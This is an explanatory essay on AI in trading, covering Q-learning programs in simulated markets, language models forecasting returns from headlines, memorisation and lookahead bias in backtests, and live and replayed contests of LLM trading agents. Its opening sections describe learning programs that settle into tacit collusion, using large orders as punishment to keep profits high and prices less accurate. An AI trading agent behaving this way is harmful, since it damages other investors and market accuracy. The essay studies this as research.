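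The learning programs can't communicate or see one another's orders. Each observes three numbers: the last round's price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. It keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every combination of these numbers and order size. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

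In this method, called Q-learning, α is the weight on the latest result and ρ is the weight on future profit. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is 100, the profit is 20 and the discounted future profit is 90, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time passes.

In a wide range of settings, the programs ended up trading less and making more money than competitors would. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened.

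When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the last price shows roughly how heavily everyone traded. At first, large orders earn the most because the other programs are choosing at random. All the programs then switch to large orders, and the profit from those orders falls to the competitive level. Occasional random choices reveal that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. The programs settle into placing small orders after moderate price moves and large orders after big ones.

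The large orders work as a punishment. In the example, a trader who buys 4,500 shares makes an extra $2,250 once, but loses $2,000 in every later round in which both traders go back to buying 4,000. Two such rounds more than cancel the gain. Economists already knew that rational traders could sustain high profits this way. These programs did so without any model of their rivals, and Dou and colleagues call the result collusion through "artificial intelligence".

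With more noise, or fewer investors who ignore the news, prices reveal too little for this to work, but profits stay high for a different reason. A large purchase does badly if noise traders happen to be buying too, because they push up the price. The program then lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a large order does unusually well, the program repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. As a result, only underestimates of large orders persist. All the programs trade too cautiously, and each makes more money because the others do too. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

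The same high profits can thus come from a rule that deters rivals or from a failure to learn. Only the first resembles strategic competence at all, and nobody can distinguish the two by profits alone. An experimenter can distinguish them by adding noise, which weakens collusion based on deterrence and strengthens collusion based on a failure to learn, but nobody can run that test on a real fund.

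Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate. In the example, the price should move by $12. It moves by $8 when traders compete and by $6 when they hold back, so the error grows from $4 to $6. In the simulations, higher profits from collusion were also associated with lower liquidity, and collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew.

### Objections to the collusion result

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because, he argues, it means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny that there was any agreement or intent. They define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning profits above the competitive level when each could gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense. The choice of word doesn't affect prices, but it matters in law because antitrust authorities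 generally look for communication or shared intent.

Training time is a more serious problem. Yang (2025) notes in his discussion of the study that it concerns how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. Learning can take a very long time to stabilise because each program updates only one entry in its table per round. A table that distinguished 30 prices, 10 values for each of the two assets and 15 order sizes would have 45,000 entries. Visiting each one 100 times would take at least 4.5 million rounds, or about 46 years of trading at one round a minute.

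Dou and colleagues have in mind firms that trade at very high frequency, whose programs would take less time to learn to collude. They also found collusion across a broad range of learning speeds and amounts of random experimentation. A firm could train its program in a simulator before using it. But the programs in the study learned alongside one another in a market whose rules and participants never changed. Programs that different firms had trained separately might not collude when they first traded against each other, and real markets would probably change before the programs learned to.

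Q-learning is also a simple method, which Dou and colleagues chose because it is transparent and many more advanced methods build on it. A better learner should be less prone to the second kind of collusion, since it would be more likely to discover that large orders are profitable. It might learn the first kind faster, or it might find a way to deviate without triggering the punishment. The study also fixes the number of informed traders, whereas high profits in a real market would attract new traders who had not learned to limit their orders.

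### Language models in experimental markets

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about markets, so they can trade sensibly without millions of practice rounds. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning and colleagues ran a version of the bubble experiment with language models. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value, and they produced much smaller bubbles and less varied strategies than people do.

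Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) gave models roles in a simulated stock market, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. The models kept to their roles, and the market showed some features of real ones, including bubbles. This is weaker evidence about how the models would trade without assigned roles, because a model told to follow momentum will help create a bubble by following its instructions.

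Newer work suggests that language models are not naturally sober traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded an asset with a true value of 14. In both settings tested, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, much as it does in human markets.

Differences in the models, their instructions or the market design could each explain why these results disagree. A model may also trade near true value because it recognises a famous experiment, which many papers and textbooks describe. A bubble doesn't prove that the traders are incompetent, since one who buys at 16 and sells at 20 before the crash has done well, even though both prices were too high. Measuring skill would require knowing which traders made money from the bubble and whether they could do it again against different opponents.

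The lack of variety could also add to crowding if many traders used the same model. A simulated market would exaggerate this danger if it were filled with copies of one model, and might hide it if it mixed different models and people.

### What the simplified settings leave out

Experimenters give traders information that real firms spend heavily to find. Each trader in the auctions receives its exact limit, and the informed programs in Dou and colleagues' market receive the asset's true value. These experiments therefore test how well a trader uses an advantage but show little about whether it can find one.

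The human opponents also have limited incentives and means to adapt. De Luca and Cliff's participants played for at most £60 over half an hour, and they couldn't hire a programmer, buy faster equipment or study the programs' past trades overnight. De Luca and Cliff changed the traders' limits every two rounds, and the programs still did better, but the auction rules stayed the same. Most of these markets have no borrowing, so they can't produce the forced sales that caused losses on trades based on good forecasts in August 2007.

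Bao and colleagues call for experiments with several assets and with markets that don't settle so easily. Longer contests would also help. Experienced traders could study a program's record and rewrite their own software between sessions, and the program would have to adapt without its designers' help.

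## Language models as forecasters of stock returns

Outside the laboratory, traders have to work out for themselves what an asset is worth. Much of the information they need is text, such as news, company accounts and transcripts of executives discussing results with analysts. Language models can read this quickly and cheaply. Researchers have tested whether a model's reading of a text predicts the share price, usually with a fixed rule that turns each reading into a trade.

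### GPT-4 and the headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the best-known of these tests in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). In the 2025 version, they gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines published between October 2021 and May 2024 about 4,123 American companies. The training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so it should not have included what happened after the headlines appeared.

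Lopez-Lira and Tang prompted the model to act as a financial expert and judge whether a headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The model had to answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN and explain its answer in a sentence. They scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0. A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool rated this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders could lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

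About 82% of the headlines came out overnight, between 4pm and 9am. For these, the simulated strategy bought shares in companies with good news and shorted those with bad news, in equal amounts, when the market opened. It closed every position at the end of the day.

| Overnight news, before trading costs | Previous close to open | Open to close |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the portfolio gained | 93.3% | 58.1% |
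| Average daily return | 3.06% | 0.34% |
| Part from shares bought on good news | 1.27% | 0.08% |
| Part from shares sold short on bad news | 1.79% | 0.26% |

A trader could not have earned the returns in the first column by reading the news, because the positions had to be in place before the headlines came out. That column shows that GPT-4 usually agreed with the market about what the news meant. The 93% is also a share of days, not headlines. A portfolio of 41 equal, independent bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, would make money on about 90% of days, so the model could misjudge many headlines and still reach that figure.

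The second column shows the drift, the further movement of prices after the open, which a trader could try to capture. Trading on it had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs. The same positions gained another 0.19% the following day and nothing measurable after that.

Most of the drift followed bad news, and it was much larger in small companies. Going from a bad headline to a good one raised the return after the open by about 1 percentage point for companies below the 20th percentile of New York Stock Exchange firms by size, compared with 0.17 points for the rest. Small companies' shares also cost the most to trade and are the hardest to sell short. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists the extra return on such illiquid shares among the problems that researchers often understate.

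How quickly prices adjusted also depended on the type of news. They adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but more slowly to reports of executives trading their own companies' shares.

Trading costs can eliminate the strategy's profit because its daily turnover is about 190% of its capital. If buying and selling a position together cost 10 basis points, costs take up 19 of the strategy's 34 basis points of daily return, and its Sharpe ratio falls to 1.29. If they cost 20 basis points, daily costs rise to 38 basis points and the strategy loses money. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited.

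Larger models generally did better. GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while the much older GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT had negative ones. Lopez-Lira and Tang infer that financial reasoning emerges as models grow. The pattern has exceptions, though. DistilBART, a compressed model with well under a billion parameters, had a ratio of 1.26, compared with 0.97 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

### What happens when rivals read as well

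Lopez-Lira and Tang also built a theoretical model in which some traders understand news immediately and others take longer. For example, good news might make a $100 share worth $110. Traders with half of the influence on the price see this immediately, while the others think the share is worth $106. The price opens at $108 and later rises by $2. If half of the slower traders start using a good language model, the price opens at $109 and later rises by only $1. A trader who was already using a language model then earns half as much, even though the model is just as good at interpreting news as before.

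The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the decline suggestive evidence that wider use of language models has made prices more accurate.

The evidence is weak. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over a single quarter and about 1.5 when measured over five months, so the whole decline is only a little over two standard errors. More than half of it came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until November 2022. Some funds were already using earlier language models, but it is hard to believe they caused so large a drop so soon.

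### When the model remembers the answer

A model tested on a period covered by its training data may remember what happened. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, naming only the statistic and the date. Its average error for the unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for dates before its October 2023 training cutoff and 0.26 points for later dates.

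The model was told to use no information from after 2010 when forecasting whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%, but the instruction made no difference. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between then and its actual training cutoff. After that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, although this covers only about five quarters.

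Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can infer a model's forecasting skill from its answers about periods covered by its training data. The model may have memorized the outcome it forecasts correctly, and even when its forecast is wrong, it may have memorized the outcome but be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know it.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured how much a model's memory affects its predictions from headlines. They asked Llama 3.3 whether a company's shares had risen or fallen on a given date, without showing it any news. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after the announcement of a government loan, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%.

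They then compared days the model seemed to remember with days it didn't. When apparent memory was one standard deviation higher, the model's reading of a headline was about a third more predictive of the next day's return. They found no such effect in 2024, after the model's training cutoff.

Memory seems to inflate these results but may not explain all of them. The days a model remembers are often days of dramatic news, when prices may drift further anyway. The 2024 result can't settle the matter, because by then the model almost never claimed to remember anything, which left little variation to test. *Discussion*, a set of slides from a conference session on the paper, adds that the model's readings could still predict outcomes after the cutoff.

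### Hiding names and limiting what models read

Researchers often remove names and dates from text to try to prevent recall. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, did this with headlines from GPT-3.5's training period. Simulated profits rose, although Glasserman and Lin had expected them to fall. In their interpretation, profits rose because GPT-3.5 made little use of its memory of returns, while its general knowledge of a company had interfered with its reading of the headline.

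Newer models may make better use of what they memorised in training, and they often recognise text that has been anonymised. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In *MemTrial* (2026), models divided money among types of asset without seeing any dates. GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month in the period before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards.

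A more reliable but more expensive remedy is to train a model only on text published before the test period. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes early models of this kind, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) extends the method to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

*DatedGPT* (2026) compares date-limited language models with ordinary ones on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in the signal from a date-limited model with 1.3 billion parameters was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. The figures for two ordinary models with 3 and 4 billion parameters were 29.5 and 26.1 basis points. Memory evidently added little here, and even a small model could extract a useful signal from a headline.

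That comparison is reassuring only about small models. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) cites research showing that memorisation increases with model size, so it might give a different result for the large models that funds would want to use.

### News matched to the wrong price

A backtest can also be wrong because it mistimes the news, even if the model has memorized nothing. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4pm on Tuesday. The company reports bad results at 5pm, and the shares open at $92 on Wednesday and close at $91.50. If the database gives only the date of each article, a researcher may pair Tuesday's news with Tuesday's closing price. The simulated trader then sells short at $100, an hour before the company reports, and makes $8.50 a share by Wednesday's close. A real trader who sold short at Wednesday's open would have made 50 cents.

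By Lopez-Lira and Tang's figures, a simulation that wrongly traded their overnight headlines at the previous close would have earned about 3.4% a day, ten times the 0.34% available after the open.

Time stamps don't always keep out text written after the price move that the model is meant to predict. A website may publish a story at 9am and add a paragraph at noon about the fall in the shares, without changing the time stamp. An article explaining why a share fell one morning will also appear to predict that day's return very well. Careful researchers therefore treat an article with only a date as available at the end of that day, and discard stories about price moves.

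### Calls, accounts and embeddings

Some researchers convert each news text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and fit a statistical model that links those numbers to past returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared this method with asking GPT-4 whether the news was good or bad. On overnight news, trading on the embeddings produced a Sharpe ratio of 2.53, close to GPT-4's 2.97. On news published during trading hours, where the statistical model had about a quarter as many examples to learn from, the embeddings reached 1.71 and GPT-4 reached 2.63. The advantage of a general model like GPT-4 was that it didn't need past returns to learn from.

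Models can also forecast what companies will do. Gao and colleagues had a model read earnings calls, and it successfully predicted companies' investment spending two quarters later. Here too, its forecasts were better when it seemed to remember the outcome, by about 12% for each standard deviation increase in apparent recall. The problem may be worse for company accounts. According to *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, Levy (2026) found that models' representations of financial statements predicted changes in earnings mainly when the models had trained on text published after those statements.

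Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy studied share prices on the days when companies report earnings. The usual measure, how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts, explains about 5% of the variation in that day's price moves. The best AI models explained about 17%, according to Chicago Booth. But the models were explaining moves that had already happened, and a trader can't profit from that.

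### A sealed test on news from 2026

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, designed a test to avoid all these errors. They wrote down their hypotheses and trading rules in advance, recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan, and kept the test period's prices locked until the plan was final. The test used news about S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026, with names, dates and price moves removed. They tested one model they had trained on earlier news and returns, and three commercial models released in October 2026. All four models output probabilities instead of text.

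Dehkordi and colleagues had language models read the news published since the previous close at 9:15 each morning and forecast how each share would perform. They ranked the companies by forecast and by actual price move, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For the commercial models, the average daily correlation was between 0.074 and 0.077 for the move from the previous close to the open, and approximately zero for the move from the open to the close.

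The test covered about 100 companies a day, or 25,000 forecasts a year, so even a correlation of 0.075 could be valuable. If those forecasts were independent bets that someone could place at the previous close, Grinold's law would give an information ratio of about 12, six times Medallion's. A trader who started at the open would have had none of this advantage. Even the overnight figure overstates the models' skill, because early-morning trading begins at 4am and part of the move had already happened by 9:15.

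The commercial models picked the masked company out of four candidates 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company gets. They may also have been trained on text about the test period, since they were released after it ended. But memory could only have helped them, so their failure to predict anything after the open is hard to dismiss.

The model that Dehkordi and colleagues trained themselves shows that even careful validation can mislead. The correlation between its forecasts and the whole day's move was 0.055 and 0.065 in two separate quarters of 2025, but only 0.020 in the sealed test. In simulated trading from the open to the close, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 before costs, and d1-ultra, one of the commercial models, had a ratio of 0.10. The strategies traded more than four times their capital every day, so costs of 10 basis points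 on each purchase or sale produced heavy losses.

The drop from Lopez-Lira and Tang's 2.97 can't be attributed to competition since 2024, because the samples differ. The S&P 500 contains only large companies, for which they had already found little drift, while their sample included thousands of smaller ones. A fair test of whether competition has weakened the result would repeat their exercise on small companies with news from 2026. The sealed test also lasted only seven months and gave the models only titles and short extracts, so it doesn't show what the strongest general-purpose models could do with full documents and time to investigate.

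### Whether good reading is strategic competence

Predicting how the market will react to a headline involves thinking about other people. GPT-4 had to infer that investors would care more about Humana's lost premium than about the word "buyback". But those investors weren't responding to GPT-4, and GPT-4 had no trading plan of its own to revise. Lopez-Lira and Tang set the rule of buying at the open and selling at the close, and the simulation kept following it while the Sharpe ratio fell by four-fifths.

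Dehkordi and colleagues came closer to testing a strategic skill when they showed the models both the news and the day's price move and asked whether traders had overreacted or underreacted. A trader who could answer this would know when to trade against the market, but the models could not answer it. One model classified 5,021 cases as underreactions, in which the price had moved against the news, and on average those prices had still not caught up with the news 20 trading days later.

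Fast, accurate reading is therefore better described as an information advantage. It is profitable as long as others read more slowly or less well, much as a microwave link is profitable until rivals build their own. A firm with the best model could keep this advantage for some time, and could renew it by improving the model faster than its rivals improve theirs. Prices in the 2026 test may have reflected the news by the open partly because other programs had already read it, so the lack of profit doesn't show that the models read badly.

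In these studies the researchers chose the news, the holding period and the trading rule, so the models had no opportunity to detect that trading on headlines was no longer profitable and switch to another strategy.

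## Language models running portfolios

An LLM trading agent decides for itself what to buy, how much to invest and when to change course, unlike the models in the headline tests.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes the basic trading loop. At each decision time, a program collects prices, news and the state of the account into a prompt. The model returns orders in a fixed format, such as buying one stock until it makes up 8% of the account and selling half of another. The program sends the orders to a broker or a simulator and updates the account, and the next prompt includes the result. Some agents can also use tools. In the AI-Trader contest, the model starts with only current prices and its holdings, and it can search the web, read news or run a calculation before it decides.

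The model doesn't change from one round to the next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaForgeBench* that it has no built-in memory of the trades it has just made. It can use its reasons for buying a stock last week only if the program saved them and puts them back into the prompt. Any plan that lasts longer than one round therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

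Researchers test these agents on live prices or on a replay of past ones. A live test can't accidentally reveal the future to the agent, but researchers can't repeat it or test a newer model on the same days. They can repeat a replay as often as they like, but the model's memory of the period and mistimed news can distort the results, as they can in the headline tests.

### Live contests

Alpha Arena, a live trading contest run by the AI lab nof1, is the most visible of the public leaderboards, according to Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. In its first season, in late 2025, six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts on the exchange Hyperliquid. After 17 days, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had made a profit and the other four had lost money.

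Seventeen days is far too short to rank the models. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2, about what Medallion achieved, would have a one in three chance of losing money over that time. If six traders had no skill and each had an even chance of making money, at least two would profit 89% of the time. A trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 for 17 days of profit to be two standard errors above zero.

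The next season moved to US stocks and gave each model four accounts with different rules. An unreleased version of Grok did best. The extra accounts add less evidence of skill than they seem to, because all four trade through the same few weeks. If a model tends to buy technology shares and those shares rise, it will probably do well in every account.

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong, ran at about the same time as Alpha Arena's first season. Six models traded US and Chinese stocks from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and ten cryptocurrencies from 1 to 14 November.

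| Return | US stocks | Chinese stocks | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.56% | +1.31% | −14.80% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | +8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.11% | +0.84% | −15.30% |
| GPT-5 | +1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |
| Market index | +1.87% | +1.65% | −14.30% |

Qwen, a winner in Alpha Arena, came fifth in two of these markets and last in the third. Three models beat the index in US stocks, one in cryptocurrencies, and none in Chinese stocks. Fan and colleagues conclude that general intelligence doesn't automatically make a model good at trading, and that controlling risk is what makes an agent robust across markets. Five weeks of returns can't support conclusions that broad. MiniMax beat the US index by 7.7 percentage points, but a portfolio as volatile as MiniMax's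 typically moves by about 8 points in five weeks.

Holding cash is enough to explain DeepSeek's lead in cryptocurrencies. It kept some of its money in cash, up to 41% at one point, while the market fell. An investor who kept 15% in cash throughout and put the rest into the index would have lost the same 12.2%. Deciding to hold cash before a fall could be a real skill, or it could be habitual caution, and we can't distinguish the two from one fall.

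Fan and colleagues describe in detail two trades in which the same caution helped DeepSeek once and hurt it once. On 10 October, DeepSeek found news of threatened US tariffs on China and cut technology from about 99% of its US portfolio to 70%, avoiding much of the Nasdaq's fall of over 3% that day. Later that month, it favoured energy and bank shares in China because of a report of a "structural slow bull" market, and it missed most of a rally.

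A third contest seems to favour DeepSeek. In a seven-week test on US stocks that ended on 9 January 2026, DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 4.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, attribute the poor results of GPT-5 and Claude to short-sighted reasoning and a tendency to repeat the market's consensus. But they read the models' decisions after they knew the results, which made it easy to find faults in the weaker models' reasoning. They also compared the models with two human experts, using funds associated with the investors Bill Miller and Cathie Wood, which gained about 10% and 8%, but two famous managers are not a fair sample of human investors.

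Longer contests don't settle the ranking quickly either. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade on live prices with simulated money for 30 days in April and May 2026. Pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 19 to 29 times, depending on how the agents were set up. Rankings by scores for behavior such as using tools well or following rules had only 0 to 8 swaps. But these steadier scores don't necessarily measure trading skill. Among the agents with extra tools, Grok-4.20 had the highest return and the lowest score for using those tools.

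Zhang and colleagues found that the same model could trade very differently from one run to the next, even on identical prices and with the random element in its choice of words turned off. Some models bought a stock immediately after selling it, even when the prompt set a minimum holding period. The researchers therefore prefer to have a model write the code for a strategy, which then behaves identically every time it runs. However, this approach measures skill at designing strategies, and the finished code adapts only in ways the model wrote into it.

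### Ninety-one replayed runs

Replays let a researcher run each model several times in several kinds of market. Wang did this in November 2026 with the benchmark rta-bench-1, which covers three periods in the US stock market. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold shares in up to 10 of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it sees its account and, for each stock, recent price movements and up to three recent headlines. Its orders go through at the next morning's open, with trading costs. Each period has one version with real names and dates and another that hides them.

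The table gives results from the runs with hidden names. The trend-following rule buys stocks whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range of the six models' average returns | Trend-following rule | Agents' average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally (to 11 November) | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
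| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the market in 2022, but mainly because they held so much cash. In 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. They sold near the bottom and bought back late, as frightened human investors often do.

The comparison with trend following makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. Wang's list contains companies that are large today, so it leaves out those that shrank or failed after 2020. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% that year. But the agents chose from the same list and still did much worse than the rule.

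Wang looked for skill by splitting each run's return into alpha and the parts due to four exposures: the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the exposures made up 78% of the return, counting every part as positive. For example, if market exposure added 4 points to a return and stock selection subtracted 1, exposure would make up 80%.

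A single run is a weak test because, with about a year of daily returns, the standard error of its alpha was about 7 percentage points. An agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. These models are therefore very unlikely to share a large alpha, though one good model among the six could still have gone unnoticed.

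Wang also compared each of the agents' 9,101 trades with 1,000 random versions, which replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill should beat half of these versions on average, and the agents beat 54%. Seven runs did better than 95% of their random versions, and six did worse than 95%. With whole portfolios instead of single trades, the agents beat 48% of the random versions.

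Reading the news didn't measurably improve the agents' returns. All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good headlines, but good headlines had almost no relation to the next week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines from two of the models, their returns fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Giving each stock another company's headlines made no measurable difference either. The stocks were all from large US companies, whose prices adjust to news quickly, so the result may not hold for smaller ones.

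Wang used a simple rule to show how easily a replay can make a losing strategy look profitable. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports good results or a better outlook, and sells short after a bad one. On the 2026 data, the rule appeared to earn 32.0 basis points per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date and traded from one close to the next. When the test used each headline's actual time and traded from the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from trades on the 178 headlines published after the close, which appeared to earn 103 basis points each. Without those trades, the rule would have lost money even in the faulty test.

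A builder who makes this mistake could believe for months that an agent has an edge. Chance can also mislead builders. Two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

The agents followed instructions well. One rule telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked risky reduced the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. None of the risk rules Wang tested in that study improved the model's choice of stocks.

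All six models were small or mid-sized, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each made its decision in one step, without tools or long-term memory. A stronger model with time to investigate might do better. An earlier study, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), also found that language-model strategies underperformed. Its backtests covered two decades that the models could have read about in training, which should, if anything, have inflated their results.

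### The agent that returned 85%

The best evidence that a language model can beat the market by a wide margin seems to come from *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), usually called KTD-Fin after its benchmark. Ten leading models traded shares in the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index, on prices from January 2024 to April 2026. Qwen3.6-Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the index. Four other models beat the index, including GPT-5.5 (61.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (58.8%).

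The test hid company names and dates, and the models saw only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the companies, and in the best attempt the right company was among the five guesses only 10.2% of the time. The models are therefore unlikely to have earned their returns by remembering how particular stocks had performed.

Almost none of Qwen's return was alpha. For each day, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much stocks had gained in general and how much extra the market had paid for nine characteristics, such as momentum and volatility. They then calculated what Qwen's holdings should have earned from their characteristics alone. The 85.3% is the median of several runs. The breakdown uses the average of those runs, which was lower:

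70.3% = 41.8% (general rise in stocks) + 29.2% (characteristics) − 0.7% (stock selection)

All ten models, including the one that lost money overall, gained between 11.8 and 29.2 percentage points from the characteristics of the stocks they chose. This could reflect skill, as Qwen might have worked out that fast-rising, volatile stocks would do well in this period. But a preference that so many models share looks more like a common habit than a discovery. The habit made money from 2024 to 2026 but could lose money in a different market. It could also lead to crowding, even among firms that use models from different suppliers.

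Qwen also spread its money across many stocks. On the usual definition, its concentration score of 0.005 matches that of a portfolio holding about 200 stocks in equal amounts. A portfolio containing most of the index can earn little alpha from picking individual stocks.

The best of 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on past prices, did at least as well as Qwen, the most successful language model, with much less risk. It returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, compared with 1.13 for Qwen. Its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. However, picking the best of 18 after the results are known overstates how well conventional models perform as a group, and the simplest of them trailed the index.

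Claude Opus 4.7 had the best selection alpha, at +0.2% over more than two years, and the other nine models' alphas were negative. The four worst, from −38.5% to −77.8%, were also the four that traded most. At the benchmark's rates, the heaviest traders would have paid at least 10% of their capital a year in trading costs, which probably explains part of their poor alpha. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the four, at −43.0%. It is newer than the DeepSeek models that did well in the live contests, and it traded in a different market, but its result is a reason not to conclude much from those earlier successes.

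*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports another large gain, a 34.5% return in a simulated account between 11 March and 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The system combines language-model analysts with a rule that buys stocks with strong momentum, but during those months preset fallback rules replaced the language models' reports, so the gain isn't evidence about language models. The account also fell further from its peak than the index fund did. In replays with the language models switched on, the system again beat the index. But a version that always kept the same share in cash earned almost as much as one that set the share according to the models' view of the market, so that part of their judgement added little to the return.

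### Tests of stronger models

The models in KTD-Fin were among the strongest available in spring 2026. Barton and colleagues tested a later model, Claude Fable 5, and two Qwen models that cost much less to run. They took 416 situations that their trading agents had faced, gave each model the same information, and compared its choice with the best one available in hindsight. All three models fell short of the best choice by between 263 and 264 basis points. When they had to choose a trade, all three did about as well as chance.

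When Fable 5 faced the same situation several times, it changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models. This greater consistency had no measurable value, and running the test with Fable 5 cost $203.61, about 25 times as much as with the cheaper Qwen model. The situations came from just seven days, and the models had to work with information chosen for them, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger model could find better information or invent a better strategy.

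GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer to testing those skills. Quantitative trading is one of its 11 fields, and SemiAnalysis says a specialist company, Third Moment, helped make the trading tasks. At the launch in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best both at quantitative trading and overall, but its overall score was only 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

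Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% overall and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Such a fast rise suggests that the tasks won't stay difficult for long. The overall scores are a poor guide to trading ability, because they combine trading with fields like biology and law, and Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lower some models' scores in three of those fields. Even a perfect score on the trading tasks wouldn't show that a model could keep making money after its rivals had adapted.

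### Thousands of agents in use

Barton and colleagues also studied agents that members of the public set up and, in many cases, funded. The researchers' company built both systems they describe. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrency tokens with their owners' money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Every account used the same Qwen model, and owners could adjust settings such as risk and trade size and add written instructions.

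On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. In the busiest minute, they made 441 purchases. Similar decisions are unsurprising when thousands of agents use the same model and see the same market, although similar instructions from their owners may also have contributed. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two portfolios rose from 30% to 47%.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. This is weaker evidence of herding because the agents together took about 100 actions every ten minutes anyway.

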